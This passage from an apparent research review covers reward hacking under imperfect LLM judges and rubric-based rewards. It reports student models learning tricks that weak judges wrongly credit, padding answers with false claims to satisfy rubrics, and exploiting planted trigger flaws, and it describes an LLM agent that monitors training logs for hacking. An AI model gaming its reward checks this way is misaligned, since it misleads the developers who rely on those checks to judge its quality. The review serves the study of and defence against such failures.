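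Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to how much of each score came from the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a trick that the student might have learned, and searched for the step at which the trick had spread. It flagged all six hacked runs, and the best version's estimates of when the trick spread were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also flagged all six with each of four models, but its estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three runs each. Looking at change over time therefore seems to matter more than the specialised design. All the runs in this comparison were hacked, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

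### A judge that misapplies the criteria

Experiments with planted biases do not measure how often ordinary judges go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two judges that had no planted bias, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria, but its marks were not used in training.

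On the untrained student's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were false acceptances.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. They counted each of these new credits as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, student models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak judge.

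The share of new credits that are the judge's mistakes can rise without the student discovering new tricks. When real improvements run out, this share grows even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. But the student's HealthBench score also fell under the weak judge, from 29.3 at step 200 to 27.7, after rising from 21.4. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.6 by the end.

The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. It accepted a criterion that the answer only partly met, as in the bicarbonate example, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. This pattern suggests that splitting criteria with several parts could reduce the mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

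Because the panel is not ground truth, the researchers also compared the judges with about 3,200 expert marks each in medicine and science. On a measure that averages performance on passes and fails, the strong judge and each panel member scored about 80 out of 100. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A gap of only four to six points on a fixed test accompanied a large difference in training, although the training comparison used one student per judge in each subject.

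*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, in which a stronger judge from another model family regrades the student's answers every 20 steps. It also tracks the training reward, because a remedy can appear to prevent hacking when it only slows training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

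In the same test, the panel gave the untrained student 75 out of 100 when the student's prompt included the medical rubric and 25 when it didn't. Training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38. The student could already satisfy most criteria when told what they were, so much of what it had to learn from training was which points a rubric was likely to include.

### Criteria that miss what matters

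The strong judge applied the medical criteria fairly well, but its student still got worse in other respects. When the panel members compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
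|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid. Facts that belong in a good answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer can be wrong or padded. The student responded by writing longer answers, which grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and had more false claims. Meeting more of the "contain" criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher share of claims being false, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from the extra length.

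The 78.4% probably overstates the problem. The judges had no question-specific rubric, but their general instructions named conciseness as a quality and told them to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. The result also depends on the questions. On HealthBench questions, the trained student's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here. Among the 718 of those questions for which both methods produced a winner, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57%.

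A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In both medicine and science, student models trained with the strong judge lost less overall quality than those trained with the weak judge, but they still lost some.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a student's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm. They compare reversed criteria to a negative J and incomplete ones to a smaller positive J. The comparison is helpful for criteria left out at random, but it fits less well here because the missing criteria all concerned errors and padding, and meeting the remaining criteria encouraged both.

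There is only weak evidence that adding criteria about what to avoid helps. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the student model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2. They suggest that a model writing a rubric is bad at guessing which mistakes a student will make. HealthBench may also be a poor test of pitfall criteria, because 76% of the weight in its own rubrics is on what a response should include.

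Reference answers made more difference. Gunjal and colleagues trained students on 3,500 HealthBench questions with different sources of reward and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
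| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model writing the rubric could see from the reference answer what an expert would consider important. A more capable model could partly make up for not having a reference, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one led to a score of 34.2. The difference between 35.9 and 34.8 is small and could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final test, so some of the gains may come from learning what that model scores highly.

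### Two judges and their disputes

Another remedy is to keep the rubric and change the judge, since judges differ a good deal in how well they apply rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where J ranged from about 0.11 to about 0.70. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics with five different judges. The trained models scored between 29.6 and 33.9 on HealthBench, compared with 25.7 before training.

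The researchers then combined pairs of judges. A plain average of two judges' grades did no better than the better judge alone, so they made two changes. One was to give more weight to a confident judge. Each judge assigns a probability to every grade from 1 to 5, which gives an expected grade *E* and a variance Var. The combined reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{5} \cdot \frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}_j}$$

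If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is evenly split between 1 and 5, their weights are 1 and 0.2. The combined grade is about 3.8, whereas a plain average of the expected grades would be 3.5.

The other change was to drop disputed answers. If an answer's two grades differed by more than 1.2 points, it got the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so it had no effect on training.

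| Training judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, disputes dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputes dropped | 36.4 |

GPT-4o-mini graded both this test and some of the training. When GLM-5.3-Flash, an unrelated model, regraded the answers, the last combination still came first, scoring 35.5 against 33.2 for the best single judge.

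Dropping disputes may not cause all of this gain. The researchers varied the cut-off for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair and tested the students on 1,000 questions. The score was 31.4 with no answers dropped, 27.3 with 2% dropped, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would hurt when dropping 5% helps, so scores probably vary by several points from one training run to the next, and the best cut-off probably owes part of its score to luck. The reported intervals don't include this variation, because they reflect only the choice of test questions.

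The results on questions with known answers are also less encouraging. The researchers trained five students per setting on the science rubrics and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Students trained with the best combination of judges scored 41.2%, and those trained with the best single judge scored 40.6%, which is not a significant difference.

In four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher grade in 99.6% of the disputed answers. In one case, the rubric required the answer to state that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The student's answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Dropping the answer avoids rewarding a clear violation, but it also discards DeepSeek's correct low grade.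 This method also cannot remove an error that both judges make, which is the usual weakness of a jury.

### Where only expert opinion is available

Some judgments, such as which of two research projects is more worth doing, are too broad to break into criteria that experts would accept. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark kept only labels in which they had reported strong confidence. Even so, a human researcher would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

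With only 92 pairs, the true figure for Fable 5 could be anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 70%. The confidence filter probably also made the test easier than ordinary research decisions. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the people and the model, since the people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

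In medicine, by contrast, the best LLM judges matched experts on individual criteria about as well as experts match one another. Models seem better at applying criteria that experts have written down than at predicting experts' preferences without such criteria.

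## Training when only some verdicts are checked

Expert labels like those in *TASTE* are too expensive to collect for every answer a student model writes. A developer who has some labels can use them to measure the judge's error rates and adjust all the rewards, or to overrule particular verdicts. Adjusting all the rewards works only if the errors are random, because errors that follow a pattern usually have to be found and overruled one by one.

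### Correcting rewards for known error rates

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, start from a standard correction for noisy labels. It replaces the judge's reward *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

The judge in the earlier examples accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3. An accepted answer now earns (1 − 0.6)/0.3, or about 1.33, and a rejected one earns −0.6/0.3, or −2. A right answer earns an average of 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1, and a wrong one earns an average of 0.6 × 1.33 − 0.4 × 2 = 0, just as they would with a perfect judge. A student that is right 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.2, even though the judge accepts 66% of its answers.

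The correction also makes the rewards noisier. The reward for a wrong answer now has a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the judge accepted only 70% of right answers, J would be 0.1, the two possible rewards would be +4 and −6, and the standard deviation would be about 4.9. The average rewards for right and wrong answers would still be 1 and 0, but estimating them equally well would take nine times as many answers. In practice, extra sampling may not make up for bad verdicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that adding errors to the rewards of two small Qwen2.5 models lowered their accuracy, even when the models wrote many more answers per question.

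In ordinary GRPO, the correction has no effect, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with true rewards. Without the division, and with the same error rates for every question, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This makes the rewards count more relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model but doesn't change which answers training reinforces, so weakening the penalty might work about as well.

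To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, or about 1,500 for GSM8K. They left half of the correct answers unchanged and altered numbers in the rest to make them wrong. These altered answers may be easier for a judge to reject than a student's plausible mistakes, in which case the estimated FPR will be too low. The number of labels needed for a given relative precision grows with 1/J², so the worst judges need the most labels to correct.

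With random errors (an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30%), the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on GSM8K from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. With real reward models, it added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming. Some of these gains could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the correction with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, where their own algebra implies it should have no effect. One student scored 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. They take the drop as a sign that the correction needs the adjusted standard deviation, but the drop more likely shows how much two equivalent runs can differ.

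### Rechecking some of the rejections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a second correction that needs only the false rejection rate (FNR). A simple weighting shows why that can be enough. Each accepted answer gets a weight equal to the FNR, and each rejected answer gets −(1 − FNR). For the judge in the example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9, so a right answer averages 0 and a wrong one −0.3, which is −J. As long as J is positive, training moves in the right direction whatever the false acceptance rate is, but for this judge the training signal is still only 0.3 times as strong as with a perfect judge.

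This correction suits rule-based checkers, whose errors are mostly false rejections. In Cai and colleagues' system, a small language model rechecks some of the rejections during training (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi) to keep the estimate of the false negative rate up to date. In a test where the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the student scored 31.2 with correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain over rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

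TinyV, another system that Gupta and Joshi review, sends every rejected answer to a small model and uses that model's verdict as the reward. It needs about ten times as many rechecks as Cai and colleagues' method, but it corrects individual verdicts instead of an average. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The small model may wrongly accept some answers, and its false acceptance rate is unreported.

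### Why a corrected average can still mislead

Even after the rewards are corrected for both error rates, a wrongly accepted answer earns 1.33 and a wrongly rejected one earns −2. These errors cancel out if they are random, but not if they follow a pattern.

In the earlier example, the answer key lists a student's most common wrong answer as correct, which gives a J of about −0.6 on that question. But the developer knows only the rates for the whole dataset, where J is positive, so the correction rescales the rewards and the student still learns the wrong answer.

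Even with the exact rates for this question, the student would learn only to avoid the common wrong answer. The formula would give −0.6 to that answer and 1 to every other answer. Right answers would average 1 and wrong ones 0, as intended, but the less common wrong answers would earn the same reward as the right one. The student needs a corrected key to learn the right answer.

This probably explains why Cai and colleagues' correction did not help when Zhu and Kang tried it on their wrong labels. It also failed on human errors in the BIRD database questions. Models trained with the correction on the original examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on examples whose errors had been fixed, and GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the correction than with ordinary GRPO. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked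 for wrong references.

### How many labels a judge can save

Developers can also use labels to check whether the student has improved. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how much a judge can reduce the number of labels needed. In the basic method, the judge grades a large set of answers, and a labelled sample is used to measure how much it overstates or understates accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. In a labelled sample of 100, it accepts 64, but only 19 of the 100 are correct. The judge therefore overstates accuracy by about 45 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 21%.

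The benefit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting of the two sources, *n* labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. For a judge with a J of 0.3 and a student that is right 20% of the time, *ρ*² is only about 0.06, so 100 labels do the work of about 107.

Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these conditions, the judge can save at most half of the labels, because a good model makes few mistakes and the judge makes at least as many. For example, if the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and the judge misses half of the model's mistakes and rejects an equal number of right answers, *ρ*² is about 0.2. Then 100 labels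 with the judge are worth about 125 without it. If all of the judge's errors are instead false rejections, 100 labels are worth about 180.

The limit assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample and that judging is about as hard as answering. It doesn't apply to a judge that is much more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could in principle make each label as useful as four. In the main experiments, on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

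This limit applies to measuring a student's accuracy, not to training it. Rad and colleagues' students improved under a checker with a J of 0.3, which no theorem about estimating averages rules out. But the developer still has to check whether the student improved. For each audit, estimating an accuracy near 90% to within 3 points takes about 380 labels, which a judge no better than the student could reduce to 190 at best.

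Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which unaudited grades reverse the correct ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions. Two students correctly answer every question the judge gets right, but one of them also correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong. That student is better, but it disagrees with the judge more often and so scores lower, which means that a student that had surpassed its judge would appear to get worse as it improved.

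### Error rates known only within limits

With few labels, the judge's error rates are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the combination that best fits the labels and the judge's verdicts. It also restricts each error rate to a range based on the labelled answers. If a judge accepts 30 of 50 wrong answers, the method limits its false positive rate to between about 52% and 67%. If it accepts 300 of 500, the range narrows to between 57% and 62%.

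These are 75% intervals, so the true rate will fairly often lie outside them. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias because the limits prevent wild estimates when labels are scarce. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If sampling noise causes most of the error, about 10% and 40% more labels would produce the same reductions. The method estimates an average failure rate without identifying which answers failed, so it could improve an audit but not supply rewards for single answers.

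### Choosing verdicts by the judge's confidence

A developer who wants to overrule verdicts has to decide which ones to recheck. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose them by the judge's confidence. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability for each option but no reasoning, and it costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6. The researchers accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other cases to GPT-6. Of 1,610 pairs of answers, 31% went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

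The savings depend on how accurate the cheap judge is on the task. On two new sets of questions about correctness, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. Combining the two matched GPT-6's accuracy, but 74% of the pairs had to be passed on to GPT-6, so it saved a quarter of the cost. Setting the threshold took relatively few labels. With about 100 labels, a cautious rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

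Confidence was a poorer guide when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long prose without a reference, all the LLM judges tested were confident but did little better than chance. This would matter more in training, which Li and colleagues did not attempt, because a student could learn to write wrong answers that a judge confidently accepts, and those answers would never reach the stronger judge. Rechecking a random sample of confident verdicts would therefore also be sensible.

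Another option is to look for the questions that produce the most errors. Gupta and Joshi report that examining 16 programs per task predicted which of the leaky unit tests in Zhang's experiment would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances.

### Outside checks on majority votes

Outside checks have been especially useful when the student's majority vote serves as the answer key, since such training often collapses without them. The vote also reduces the checking needed, because confirming the majority answer settles the reward for every answer in the group.

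*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train without any labels. The method takes the student's most common answer to each mathematics problem. Language models then translate the claim that this answer is correct into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. If the system finds a valid proof, answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

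When no proof is found, Chen and colleagues penalise the most common answer and favour the more popular of the remaining ones. Rewarding the majority would be risky, and giving every answer the same reward would teach the student nothing. Suppose four of eight answers are A, two are B, one is C and one is D. With the penalty's strength set to 1, A earns −0.25, B earns 0.33, and C and D earn 0.17 each. If all eight answers agree and no proof is found, they all earn 0. A student that gives the same answer to every question would therefore gain little from doing so, but the rewards would not push it to stop.

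For one of three students, the average score on nine tests was 35.40 with the proof checks and 35.56 with full ground truth. The other two students' scores were similarly close. This is impressive because Gupta and Joshi report that only 84.5% of the answers the proof system approved were right. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the original problem. The system can also fail to prove a right answer, and training then pushes the student away from it. If that happens mostly in one area, such as geometry, the student could unlearn that area, much as Yue and Vance's students stopped naming the capitals of former states.

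Labelling some of the problems is a more general approach. Gupta and Joshi cite *When Self-Belief Misleads*, in which labelling 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which ones to label, but not when they chose at random. A simple calculation suggests why targeting could matter. In another study they cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of the MATH-500 problems. Labelling a random 20% of the problems would reduce that to about 21%, whereas labelling only problems with wrong majority answers would reduce it to about 6%. Real targeting will do worse, since nobody knows in advance which majority answers are wrong.

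A check can help even when most of the answers it approves are wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a checking tool approved were right. Giving the approved answers more weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but counting only the approved answers made the results worse.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 10 of a student's answers to a question are right, 12 share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. The tool approves 4 of the right answers, 1 of the 12 and 6 of the scattered ones, so 36% of its approvals are right. If approved answers count twice, the right answer wins by 14 votes to 13. The six scattered approvals don't change the result because they are spread over different answers. On another question, the right answer leads by 16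 votes to 12, but the tool approves only 2 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The wrong answer would win if only approved answers counted, but the right one would still win by 18 to 17 if they counted twice. Giving approved answers extra weight therefore lets a weak check change the result of a close vote while still counting the unapproved answers.

### What the checks cost and which errors they cover

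The methods differ less in cost than in the kinds of error researchers have tried them on:

| Method | Main cost | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with both error rates | Labels for about 20% of the training problems | Random flips, real reward models |
| Correction with the false rejection rate | A small model rechecks about 10% of rejections | Random flips, format-related false rejections; failed on wrong labels |
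| Rechecking every rejection | 6% more time per training step | False rejections by a rule-based checker |
| Rechecking unsure verdicts | About 100 labels, and a stronger judge for 25% to 74% of pairs | Judges' errors on fixed tests, without training |
| Proof check | One proof attempt per group of answers | Wrong majority votes in mathematics |
| Targeted labels | Labels for 20% of the problems | Collapse under majority voting |
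| Tool approval as a weight | Running the tool on the student's answers | Wrong majority votes |

The corrections that need the least checking assume that a judge's errors are random, but real judges' errors often aren't. Checking majority votes corrects individual labels, so it can deal with mistakes the student model makes often. But most of the evidence for this method comes from mathematics, where two answers are easy to compare. Essays have no most common answer to check, so a developer would have to label them one at a time.

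None of the tests in the table includes a planted flaw that the student can trigger on any question. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against such flaws during training, each on one task or with a few models. In one of them, preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. Correcting for error rates is unlikely to help much, because once every answer contains the trigger, all answers get the same reward and rescaling can't separate them.
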